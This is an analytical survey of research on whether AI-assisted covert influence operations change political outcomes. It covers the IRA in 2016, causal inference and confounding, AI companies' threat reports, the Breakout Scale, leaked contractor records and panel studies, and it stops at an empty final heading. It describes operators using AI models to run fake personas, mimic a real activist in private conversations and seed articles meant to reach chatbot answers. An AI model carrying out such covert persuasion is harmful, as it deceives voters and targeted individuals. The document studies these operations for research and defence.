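# Measuring Whether AI-Enabled Influence Operations Change Political Outcomes

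## What influence operations are and what it means for one to change an outcome

An influence operation is a coordinated, at least partly covert effort to shape political debate or decisions. The people behind it hide who they are or who pays them. Governments run these operations against other countries and their own citizens, and private firms run them for clients. In the past few years, operators have started using generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio and video on request), which makes their material much cheaper to produce. It is hard to tell whether that material changes what voters believe, how they vote or who wins, because this requires comparing the election with how it would have gone without the operation.

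### What counts as an influence operation

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes influence operations from open campaigning by their covertness. A party's television advert may mislead, and a state broadcaster may push its government's line, but viewers can find out who is behind the message.

Misinformation is false content, whoever spreads it, and much of it comes from people who believe it. An influence operation can post true or harmless material for long stretches. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* describes "Army of Jesus", a Facebook page run by Russian operatives that gained over 216,000 followers. The operatives posted devotional messages for days, claimed on 1 November 2016 that Hillary Clinton approved of removing God from the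 Pledge of Allegiance, and resumed the devotional messages the next day. A researcher who counted only false posts would miss most of the posts that built the audience.

Hacking election systems differs from influence operations because someone who altered a vote tally could change the winner without changing anyone's mind. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) reserves the term "election interference" for attacks on the technical side of voting (registration, casting and counting ballots, and reporting results). Leaks of stolen documents fall between the two, since the theft is hacking and the publication is an attempt at influence. In 2016 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, stole emails from Clinton's campaign chairman, which WikiLeaks then published. This was separate from the social media campaign described below, so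 a study of social media posts doesn't measure the effects of the leaks.

Researchers define influence operations differently. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), a British research centre's summary of a talk by the Princeton political scientist Jacob Shapiro, uses a narrow definition that covers only campaigns by a state or an autocracy's ruling party whose content looks native to the country it targets. This excludes private contractors working for other clients. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations*, by Bateman, Hickok and colleagues (2021), uses a much broader definition that includes state propaganda on television and radio. An effect measured for years of foreign television is weak evidence about a few weeks of fake accounts, even when both are classed as influence operations.

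### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

Most research on the subject comes back to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online before and after the 2016 US presidential election. The Senate committee, working largely from data from the platforms, estimated that the IRA cost about $1.25 million a month to run. Its staff produced more than 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets. They also bought nearly 3,400 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, but spent only about $100,000 on them over two years, so early press coverage of "Russian ads" was about a minor part of the operation. Facebook estimated that as many as 126 million Americans came into contact with content from IRA pages between 2015 and 2017.

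Some of the activity took place offline. In May 2016 IRA staff used one Facebook page, "Heart of Texas", to call a protest against Islam outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and another, "United Muslims of America", to call a rival demonstration at the same place and hour. Facebook identified at least 130 events that IRA pages had promoted.

The committee concluded that the IRA worked at the Kremlin's direction to damage Clinton and help Donald Trump, although most of its content was about race, immigration, gun rights and other divisive subjects and never mentioned a candidate. Researchers can study the campaign in unusual detail because Twitter released an archive of the accounts in October 2018. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) uses 2.9 million English-language tweets from that first release.

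### Where AI enters

People working twelve-hour shifts wrote the IRA's posts, and the English-language effort was originally called the "translator project". Generative AI can take over most of that labour. A language model can draft posts and translate them into the target country's language. Image and video generators can produce faces for the accounts and footage of events that never happened. A model can also keep a fake persona's biography and tone consistent for months, reply to people who write to it, and tailor its messages to each of them.

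Influence operators first used generative AI for low-effort tasks. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) cites investigators who said operators had used it to make fake accounts, avatars and websites. In April 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an influence-for-hire operation that used its Claude model and a set of fake personas to promote clients' political narratives. Anthropic thought such operations needed new measures focused on relationship building and integration into communities, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* takes up that suggestion. The older approach is to look for posts that go viral. An operation that works through conversation may not produce any, in which case a low view count would be poor evidence that it failed.

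### From a post to an election result

Between an operator's keyboard and a changed election lie six steps.

| Step | What has to happen | What a researcher can count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production | Operators make accounts and content | Posts, adverts, personas |
| Distribution | Platforms, followers or journalists pass the content on | Followers, shares, press mentions |
| Exposure | Voters have the chance to see it | Posts that reach a person's feed |
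| Belief | Some of those voters change their minds about something | Survey answers before and after |
| Vote or turnout | The change of mind alters a ballot, or whether someone casts one | Reported votes, turnout records |
| Election result | Enough ballots change, in the right places, to alter who wins | Margins, seats, winners |

An operation can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Roughly a quarter of the IRA's adverts were never seen by anyone. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's figure of 126 million as a count of users who had the potential to view the content over two years, so it includes someone who scrolled past one post in 2015. Engagement (likes, shares, comments) at least shows that a person noticed a post, but people mostly like what they already agree with,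 so a post with a hundred thousand likes may have persuaded no one.

The later steps are even harder. An article in Government Technology, a US trade magazine, summarized the research on persuasion as showing that people who learn something new tend to shift their beliefs a little and seldom change what they do as a result. Even when an operation does switch votes, it changes the outcome only if the race is close enough. Five thousand switched votes would not change the winner where the margin is 200,000, but they could where it is 4,000.

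*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that commentators overestimated generative AI's influence on elections, and that the outsized effects predicted for 2024 did not appear. The reasons Simon and Altay give in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* include the difficulty of reaching a target audience and the limited gains from AI-driven microtargeting, in which software tailors messages to narrow groups of voters. Their argument is a good corrective to inferring an operation's effect on an outcome from its output alone. But it rests on the 2024 elections and older persuasion research, and the models available to operators have improved a great deal since.

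The steps can also involve different people. Almond and colleagues point out that an IRA tweet could affect people who never saw it, through what its readers later said and did offline. A journalist can quote a fake account with forty followers. An operation can also have second-order effects, which are political changes caused by the public reaction to its discovery. Weak results early in the chain therefore make a large effect less likely but do not rule it out.

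### Two possible worlds, one of them visible

To say that an operation changed an outcome is to compare two worlds: one with the operation, and one that is the same up to that point but lacks it. The second is the counterfactual. Statisticians have a compact notation for the comparison, which Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, set out. For any voter *i*, let Y*ᵢ*(1) stand for what she does if the operation's content reaches her and Y*ᵢ*(0) for what she does if it does not. The effect on her is the difference:

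Y*ᵢ*(1) − Y*ᵢ*(0)

Each voter experiences only one of the two conditions, so one of the two numbers is always missing. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. More data on what did happen cannot, by itself, supply the missing number.

Comparing a person before and after an influence operation does not show what the operation changed, because the person might have changed without it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, illustrates the mistake with a man who takes an aspirin for a headache. The headache goes away, but it might have gone away anyway, so how he felt an hour ago does not show how he would feel now without the pill. For the same reason, a shift in a poll after a troll campaign begins does not by itself show that the campaign caused it.

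Researchers can compare groups instead of trying to measure the effect on each individual. If chance alone decides who sees the content, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so researchers can use the unexposed group's behaviour to estimate how the exposed group would have behaved without the content. The difference between the groups' means then estimates the *average effect*, the mean change across everyone in the study.

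Two assumptions behind this method fit social media poorly. The first is that a person's behaviour depends only on her own exposure. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the counterexample of a Facebook advertisement that may make me more likely to buy a product because my friends saw it, even if I never did. In a study of trolls, exposed people may pass the message to the comparison group. If it persuades both groups in the same direction, the measured difference will be too small. The second assumption is that the treatment is one well-defined thing, but "exposure to an influence operation" might mean one retweet or six months of friendly messages from a persona. The counterfactual also needs to be defined carefully, because it could be an election with no operation or one with the same operation run without AI, and only the second isolates AI's added effect.

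An effect on an election result is harder to measure than an effect on voters, because there are millions of voters to average over but only one 2016 presidential election. Researchers cannot rerun it without the trolls to see who would have won. They instead estimate the trolls' effect on individuals and scale it up using assumptions about how many people were affected and where they lived.

### Averages and subgroups

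A *subgroup effect* is the mean change within one part of the people studied, such as undecided voters or Black voters in one city. The average effect is the mean of the subgroup effects, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose 5 per cent of voters are undecided, and an operation raises a candidate's support among them by 4 percentage points but has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.05 × 4, or 0.2 percentage points. A survey of a thousand people would almost certainly not detect an effect that small, though it could matter in a very close race.

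Opposite effects can also cancel out. If an operation raises turnout by 2 points in one half of the electorate and lowers it by 2 points in the other, the average effect on turnout is zero, but the mix of people who vote has changed. This matters for assessing the IRA, whose right-leaning accounts encouraged people to vote while some of its content for Black audiences urged them to stay home. But dividing a sample into enough subgroups will produce an apparent effect in one of them by chance, so a subgroup result is stronger evidence when the researchers named the group in advance.

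### Confounding

Outside experiments, exposure to content is not random, which allows *confounding*: exposed and unexposed people may differ in ways that would make them behave differently even if the content had no effect. Partisanship is the clearest example. Eady and colleagues found that Twitter users who called themselves strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Strong Republicans were also going to vote for Trump whether or not they saw those posts.

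Comparing how exposed and unexposed voters voted can badly mislead. In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 voters, 200 are strong Republicans. Trolls reach 160 of them and 80 of the other 800 voters. Ninety-five per cent of the strong Republicans and 40 per cent of the others vote for Trump, whether or not they saw a troll, so the trolls have no effect. But Trump wins 184 of the 240 exposed voters (77 per cent) and 326 of the 760 unexposed voters (43 per cent). Simply comparing the two groups would wrongly attribute this 34-point difference to the trolls.

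Comparing strong Republicans only with each other, and other voters only with each other, removes the gap. But this works only for differences that researchers recorded. A voter's taste for angry politics might influence both what she reads and how she votes, and few surveys measure it.

Confounding can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a medical example in which one kidney-stone treatment succeeded more often than another for both small stones (93 per cent against 87) and large ones (73 against 69), yet had the lower success rate overall because doctors gave it mostly to patients with large stones, which were harder to treat. Similarly, an influence operation that concentrated on the voters hardest to win could look ineffective or counterproductive even if it won some of them over.

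Timing can confound estimates of an operation's effect, as can differences between people. When Clinton stumbled as she left a memorial event on 11 September 2016, IRA accounts quickly posted about it, and so did many others. If her polling fell that week, the fall would coincide with a burst of trolling whether or not the trolling caused it. Almond and colleagues start from this problem and look for days when the trolls went quiet for reasons unrelated to American news.

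### Which outcome, and whose goal

"Political outcome" covers several things that need different data. Researchers can use surveys to measure attitudes, and also vote choice if they accept what people report. Official records show who turned out, but not whom they voted for. Seats and winners are public, but there are few of them and each has many causes. Policy may shift without any voter changing, because a legislator believes that a fake movement is real. Lai and colleagues single out trust in elections or government as difficult, because a researcher must first find a specific, observable change and then rule out everything else that erodes trust.

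An operation can change one political outcome without changing another. Eady and colleagues therefore tested for changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates stood, and in whether they switched candidate, went to a third party or abstained. Finding no change in policy positions would not rule out a change in voting.

Judging success also requires knowing the goal, and outsiders often don't. Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations for many years, observes in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) that those who expose operations usually lack reliable information on what the operators wanted. The IRA's conduct fits at least three goals. Its staff backed Trump before the election. They also tried to keep likely Clinton voters at home. After election day they posted more, with Instagram activity up 238 per cent, and began stirring up the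 left against Trump, which makes little sense if his victory was their only aim. A finding that no votes changed would mean the IRA failed if it aimed to elect Trump, but would leave the question open if it aimed to make Americans distrust each other and their institutions. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume the operators wanted whatever happened next, in which case no operation could ever be judged a failure.

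The intelligence agencies best placed to know a foreign government's intentions do not measure the effects of its influence operations. The National Intelligence Council's report on the 2020 US election identifies the goals of Russia and Iran with high confidence, but says it does not assess impact on the outcome because US intelligence agencies do not analyse American political processes or public opinion.

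### How little anyone had measured

People made confident claims about the effects of influence operations long before anyone had measured them. In March 2017 Clint Watts, a former FBI agent, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Russia had run the most effective influence campaign in world history. At the time, no published study had tested whether Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) had changed any American's mind.

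Four years later there was still little research. Bateman and colleagues reported on a review of 82 studies, published between 1995 and 2020, that compared people an operation had reached with people it had not. Some found effects, mostly from years of exposure to newspapers, radio and television. Only 21 concerned social media, and only one examined a foreign government using social media to sway voters in a democratic election, policymakers' main worry since 2016. That study looked at the IRA and found no effect. No study compared tactics or tracked effects over weeks or months, the length of an election campaign.

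This gap already existed when generative AI arrived. For the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Just over a third expressed fear that it would undermine democratic decision-making, and just over a fifth that it would make influence operations easier to scale. Nine claimed to measure any impact. All nine were one-off surveys or laboratory experiments that measured whether people could tell AI-generated content from human work, how far they trusted their own ability to do so, or whether seeing such content affected their memory. None measured how people voted. The review covered harms well beyond politics, so the number of these that studied influence operations would be lower still.

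More experiments alone would not have closed the gap because, as Lai and colleagues stress, a claim of change needs a baseline. Most published work on operations before generative AI consisted of separate case studies in no common format. Without knowing how much a typical operation had produced or achieved in, for instance, 2019, nobody could say how much AI had added by 2024. Lai and colleagues thought narrow questions were more promising, such as how many people failed to vote because AI-generated content sent them to the wrong polling place. In his October 2025 talk for CREST, Shapiro still saw little direct evidence of effects from influence operations, and almost no research on those that target countries in conflict.

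## What threat reports and operators' own records show

Most public evidence about AI-assisted influence operations comes from threat reports, in which AI developers, social media platforms and private investigators describe operations they have found and usually shut down. Operators' own records are rarer, and become public when somebody leaks them or when an operator pastes them into a chatbot. Both kinds of document are good evidence of what operators did but much weaker evidence of whether it worked.

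### What each observer can see

An AI company sees an operation early because its logs contain the operator's prompts, drafts and plans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used its Claude models, and acknowledges that the company loses sight of an operation once it goes live. To find out what happened next, its investigators search public sites and exchange information with other companies. A social media platform can see which accounts behave alike, how often a post was displayed and who shared it, but it may not know who wrote the post. Outside researchers have public posts and whatever the platforms release, and none of these three groups can see whether readers changed their minds. Wanless's *On Disinformation* (2020) noted that most understanding of influence operations rested on data from social media companies.

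The figures in threat reports and operators' own records measure activity (what operators produce) or reach (how many people had the chance to see it), not effects. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from a French business school's think tank, treats platform metrics as useful only where they help estimate a change in behaviour compared with a counterfactual.

An operation can publish a lot and reach almost nobody. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with most of them. Reach can also vary widely within one batch of content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to the Russian network Rybar, who generated seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found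 six of them on different X accounts. One had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and another had 57 views on an account with 827. From this, OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. The comparison is imperfect because the tweets also differed in wording, but follower count is the obvious explanation for the gap.

### The Breakout Scale

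Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale in 2020 to help investigators judge how urgent an operation is while they are still uncovering it. Investigators count the platforms that carry the operation's content and the communities that see it. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of content, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. Nimmo set out the scale's six categories again, with examples, in a handbook for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022).

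| Category | What investigators observe | One of Nimmo's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repost only each other |
| Two | Several platforms but no spread beyond the first community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on over 300 platforms and forums, mostly to silence |
| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, when influencers in Pakistan, Venezuela and elsewhere shared its posts in late 2020 |
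| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from IRA trolls |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had put online |
| Six | A direct effect on events or policy, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by a pro-Indian operation |

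A long-running operation can move up and down the scale. Spamouflage mostly stayed at Category Two, but reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos to his 1.7 million followers.

Nimmo says he is measuring *potential* impact. An operation cannot persuade people who never see its content, so the lack of an audience indicates failure, but a large audience does not prove that anyone was persuaded. Corbyn presented the leaked documents weeks before the 2019 general election, which his party lost. The Category Five rating reflects the documents' national audience but does not show whether they won or cost him votes. Category Six comes closest to measuring effect, but an investigator still has to judge whether the operation caused the event, and Nimmo offers no counterfactual test for that. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators*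 (2025) compared six frameworks and found some speculation in all of them. It judged that only the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own Impact-Risk Index gave clear scoring instructions.

"Trolling Stone", an operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report, shows how investigators arrive at a rating. ChatGPT users in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere generated articles and comments in Spanish about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The material appeared on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Medium, and operators also commented about him under *Rolling Stone Argentina*'s posts about music. Because the operation used several platforms, it could not be Category One. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and posts typically got single-digit engagement. Its social media activity alone would put it in Category Two, or Category Three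 on a generous reading. But regional news sites in Argentina appear to have published some of the articles, so OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Four. OpenAI did not say how many people read those articles. It placed the Rybar operation, which had a tweet with 150,000 views, only at the top end of Category Three because it saw no mainstream outlet pick it up.

### Operations that do not need a crowd

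The scale suits operations that try to go viral, but it can badly underrate one that works through private conversation. Anthropic banned accounts it linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

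Following Nimmo's rules, Anthropic rated this operation Category Two because the content appeared on several platforms but spread only through the group's own outlets and amplifier accounts. However, if the group aimed to recruit people inside Iran, a dozen successful conversations would have achieved a good deal without changing the rating.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, responds to Anthropic's April 2025 call for new measures with a framework that covers community integration and conversations between individuals and AI. It adds "information inherent to models", which matters because people now ask chatbots political questions. If an operator's articles enter a model's training data or the search results it uses, a voter may read their claims in a chatbot's answer without any social media platform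 recording a view. LKM's operators designed their articles to rank higher in search results, which could help the articles' claims reach chatbot answers.

The paper claims that its framework accurately measures its case studies, which the Breakout Scale struggles to assess. That claim is hard to check because nobody has an independent measure of what such operations achieved. Conversations still leave useful evidence. A model has to read a target's replies to answer them, so the AI company may hold both sides of an exchange. It could record how many people replied, how long they stayed and whether they agreed to do what the persona asked. These are still measures of engagement, and a contact may have agreed with the persona from the start.

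### What the 2025 and 2026 reports found

Eight of Anthropic's nine cases received a Breakout category: one was in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Most of the content drew little or no engagement from real users, and Anthropic broke up several operations before they had built an audience. In the Category Four case, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Wagner Group had created and funded. Anthropic found the widest authentic reach in cases like this, where state media distributed the content. The station already had its audience, so the number of listeners is poor evidence of what AI added.

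Anthropic is less sure about the reach of an operation that it traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator used Claude to ghostwrite testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic writes in one passage of its report that the testimony was delivered in a live session, and in another that it cannot confirm the testimony reached its intended audience. Reaching a few diplomats might matter more to such an operation than getting many likes, but Anthropic's evidence is weakest on whether it reached them.

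*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, reached a similar conclusion about seven operations, including Spamouflage and Russia's Doppelgänger. AI had helped the operations produce content faster and at a larger scale, but the content remained low in quality and, judging by engagement metrics, reached few real users.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) disclosed two campaigns that probably originated in China. In one, operators posed as Americans and posted comments and cartoons blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, often beside links to genuine news stories. In the other, operators attacked US tariffs and technology policy, and connected accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI rated the tariffs campaign Category One. It found little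 or no engagement with most posts, and no meaningful spread of the data-centre campaign beyond the operators' own accounts. OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs data centres, and a foreign campaign against them could make sincere local opponents look suspect. However, its report calls the debate legitimate and says the operation does not appear to have shifted public opinion.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes ChatGPT users in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Investigators sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operation's posts typically got few views. Its largest followings were on Telegram, where its channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation a low Three.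 The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

Companies also apply the scale unevenly, so a difference of one category between two companies' reports means very little. One man in Bangladesh used Claude to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories favouring the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. Anthropic rated the operation a Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms. But it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them, so the operation is a Two by Nimmo's definition.

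### How contractors keep score

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Russian company that helped run Doppelgänger, a campaign that cloned the websites of real news outlets to weaken support for Ukraine. Thousands of its internal files have leaked. Laine and Morozova (2024), journalists who reported on the files, describe a promotional video styled as a film trailer. The project's head, Ilya Gambashidze, sits at a computer in a hoodie marked "Russian Ideological Troops" while captions advertise "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks".

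The agency's routine figures also measure output. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, reports monthly totals of at least 180 memes for Germany and France, 60 caricatures, 400 comments meant to start discussions and another 120,000 automated comments. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, found that the agency's objectives for Germany also included approval ratings, and Euromaidan Press reports that the agency claimed credit for the far right's gains. A contractor can post thousands of comments while a favoured party rises in the polls and present the rise as its own success. The client cannot tell whether the comments helped unless someone estimates how the party would have done without them.

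The leak also contains a better measure. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) used 480 screenshots from Facebook's advertising software and more than 8,000 adverts that researchers had already detected to estimate how many people clicked. The agency's adverts drew over 123,000 clicks in the EU after the bloc imposed sanctions on it in July 2023. The agency counted about as many automated comments in a single month.

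*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) examines more than 3,000 of the leaked documents and concludes that some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's impact. It also finds that countermeasures did not work as intended, because the agency exploited them to strengthen its own position. Public exposure gives a contractor something to show its clients, even if few people saw the original content.

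Operators' internal reports can include setbacks as well as boasts. A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish a status report on a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. According to the report, the operators had launched hashtags and asked Japanese influencers for help, but platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. When OpenAI looked for the campaign, it found YouTube videos with at most four views and a meme with 108.

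Some contractors artificially inflate the engagement figures they track. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company, used Claude to build an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia, with about a thousand fake X accounts. Its software let users choose how many artificial views to give a politician's account, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister. Its dashboards then tracked views and likes, and in one case showed millions. Anthropic could not verify the dashboard figures.

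In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe an AI system for running realistic personas and tailoring propaganda to individuals, and profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The profiles show that the company took an interest in these legislators, but are not evidence that anyone contacted them or influenced how they voted.

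### Who benefits from a finding

Companies that sell monitoring benefit when threats look serious. In a 2026 post about elections in Bangladesh, Colombia and the Tibetan diaspora, Graphika describes AI as essential to the operations in all three. But its evidence in the Colombian case is that 176 accounts used automated posting code, and it only infers that AI makes such code easier to write. The post ends with an invitation to book a demonstration of Graphika's product. *Cheap Tricks* is more persuasive, partly because its finding of limited reach doesn't help sell monitoring.

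AI companies want to show that they catch misuse, preferably early, so it suits them to report that an operation had no audience when they shut it down. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it has found, so they are not a representative sample.

Platforms have reasons not to investigate influence operations too closely. CheckFirst estimates that Meta earned at least $338,000 from the Social Design Agency's adverts in the EU after the sanctions. The sum is trivial for Meta, but admitting that it took money from a sanctioned propaganda firm would be embarrassing and might have legal consequences. Meta also holds the data that outsiders would need to judge how widely the adverts spread.

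### From low engagement to no effect

Low engagement does not prove that these operations had no effect, though the counts can overstate their real audience. Operators buy or fake likes and views, as the Malaysian service did, and Graphika found that the Colombian network had inflated the apparent reach of partisan posts.

Other errors make the audience look smaller than it was. People can read a post without reacting to it, and radio listeners leave no trace. Private messages are even harder to follow. In the handbook by Jackson and colleagues, the data analyst João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos imagines a full WhatsApp group of 256 people, each of whom forwards a message to another full group. The message could reach about 65,500 people in the first round and 16.7 million in the second. These figures are upper limits, since real groups overlap and most members forward nothing, but researchers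 outside the groups cannot see how many people a message actually reached.

Researchers also mostly study operations that somebody caught. Suppose that 100 operations are running and ten of them reach large audiences. If investigators catch 45 of the 90 failures but only one of the ten successes, about 2 per cent of the operations in their reports will have reached a large audience, compared with 10 per cent of all operations. Reports could also overstate the success rate, because viral content attracts journalists and fact-checkers while failures go unnoticed, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

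Investigators may not be able to trace even a viral post to the people behind it. A fake news report claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai. It got millions of views before and after fact-checkers debunked it, but its origin was unclear. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* used leaked documents to link it to the Social Design Agency. Without the leak, a tally of the agency's known posts would have left out one of its most-viewed hoaxes.

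Another limitation is that AI companies see only how their own models are used. ChatGPT refused to help a user plan the campaign against Takaichi, and the operators apparently went ahead without it. The user's reports also mention the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. Operators can run these on their own machines, where no AI company can read the prompts.

View counts are better than likes for ruling out a large effect. A video with four views cannot swing a national election through persuasion. One Claude-written post on a Telegram channel of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova had about 2,000 views. If one viewer in a hundred had changed their vote because of it, that would have been about 20 votes, but this rate is hypothetical, and threat reports contain no data for estimating the real one. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti and other outlets also ran versions of the story, and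 Anthropic has no count of their readers.

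## Studies that track what individual voters saw

Threat reports can show how many screens a post reached, but not whether it changed viewers' opinions. To study this, researchers record which of an operation's posts or adverts reached each person, ask about their views or check whether they voted, and compare people who saw a lot of the material with people who saw little or none. Few studies have done this for influence operations, and most of those concern the IRA. The most detailed study of Twitter in 2016 found no sign that IRA posts changed attitudes or votes. A 2026 study of Facebook adverts from the same campaign found lower turnout among people who had seen messages discouraging them from voting.

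### How the comparison works

Most of these studies use a panel survey, in which the same people answer the same questions at two or more dates. Suppose that voter *i*'s attitude at date *t* is

*yᵢₜ = aᵢ + b·xᵢₜ + eᵢₜ*

Here *aᵢ* stands for everything about her that stays fixed, such as her upbringing, *xᵢₜ* is how much of the operation's content she has seen by then, *b* is the effect of that content, and *eᵢₜ* is everything else. If she had seen none of it at the first survey, subtracting her first answer from her second gives

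Δ*yᵢ = b·xᵢ +* Δ*eᵢ*

Measuring how each voter changes over time removes bias from fixed differences between voters. For example, a lifelong Republican whose feed is full of troll posts no longer distorts the estimate just because of their party loyalty.

Δ*eᵢ* can still confound the estimate, because exposed people might have changed differently from everyone else even without the exposure. For example, if strong partisans harden their views as an election approaches, and trolls mostly reach strong partisans, the hardening will look like an effect of the trolls in a panel study. Researchers try to correct for this by adjusting for traits they measured before exposure.

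Exposure is harder to record than the outcome. To measure exposure, researchers have used likes and retweets, the posts of every account a person follows, software that logs adverts in a browser, and a platform's own record of what appeared on screen. To measure the outcome, they can use survey answers or, in the United States, the official turnout records known as voter files. Voter files are useful because many people who did not vote tell pollsters that they did.

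### Interactions with IRA accounts in late 2017

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of the IRA's effect on individual Americans. The researchers reused a survey they had designed for another purpose. They started with 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week and whom the polling firm YouGov had surveyed in October and November 2017. Twitter later gave the researchers the identifiers of 4,256 IRA accounts, which they used to find out who had interacted with one between the two surveys. They counted likes, retweets and follows, along with weaker contact such as having a friend mention an IRA account in a tweet.

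Four of the study's six outcomes came from the surveys: how warmly respondents felt towards the other party, whether they would mind having one of its members as an in-law or colleague, where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative, and how they responded to ten policy statements. The other two came from respondents' Twitter accounts: how many political accounts they followed, and what share of those leaned towards their own party.

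About 19 per cent of the sample had interacted with an IRA account at some point. Bail and colleagues dropped everyone who had done so before the first survey, which left 44 people who first interacted with one during the month and 1,106 who did not. They found no significant effect on any of the six outcomes, and the estimates varied little with party, political interest or how often people used Twitter.

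With only 44 people in one group and 1,106 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.43 standard deviations or larger (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). Political messages rarely have effects that large. Bail and colleagues' statistical model may have been able to detect slightly smaller effects, but their main result mostly rules out very large changes in people's views.

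They partly addressed this by widening the window to run from February 2016 to April 2018, which gave them 213 people who had interacted with trolls and 1,017 who had not. They also looked separately at people with at least two interactions and people with at least three. Again they detected no effect, and the estimates leaned slightly towards less polarisation. But the only suitable question asked throughout the period was a five-point ideology scale, and people seldom change their answer to that.

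Bail and colleagues' study provides little evidence about the 2016 election. Twitter had suspended many trolls early in 2017, cutting the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100. The sample had no independents, and the researchers could not observe voting. Bail and colleagues argue that they found a null result because trolls mostly reached people who had already made up their minds. The best predictor of interacting with a troll was following political accounts from one's own side. Almond and colleagues consider the same pattern a flaw in the estimate, since people who encountered trolls differed from people who did not.

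Two other studies measured online behaviour instead of opinions. *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) covered many more Twitter users over a longer period than Bail and colleagues did. It found significant differences in users' behaviour before and after an IRA account contacted them, including how often they tweeted and in what tone. Almond and colleagues note that the paper describes these findings as correlational. Trolls may well have contacted people who were becoming more vocal about politics anyway. *Analysis of Strategy and Spread of Russia-sponsored Content in the US* (2018) used browsing logs from people who had come across IRA adverts in 2017. It found no significant change in how much news they read or how extreme their news sites were, but the logs were too heavily anonymised for the researchers to follow anyone for long.

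### Twitter timelines during the 2016 campaign

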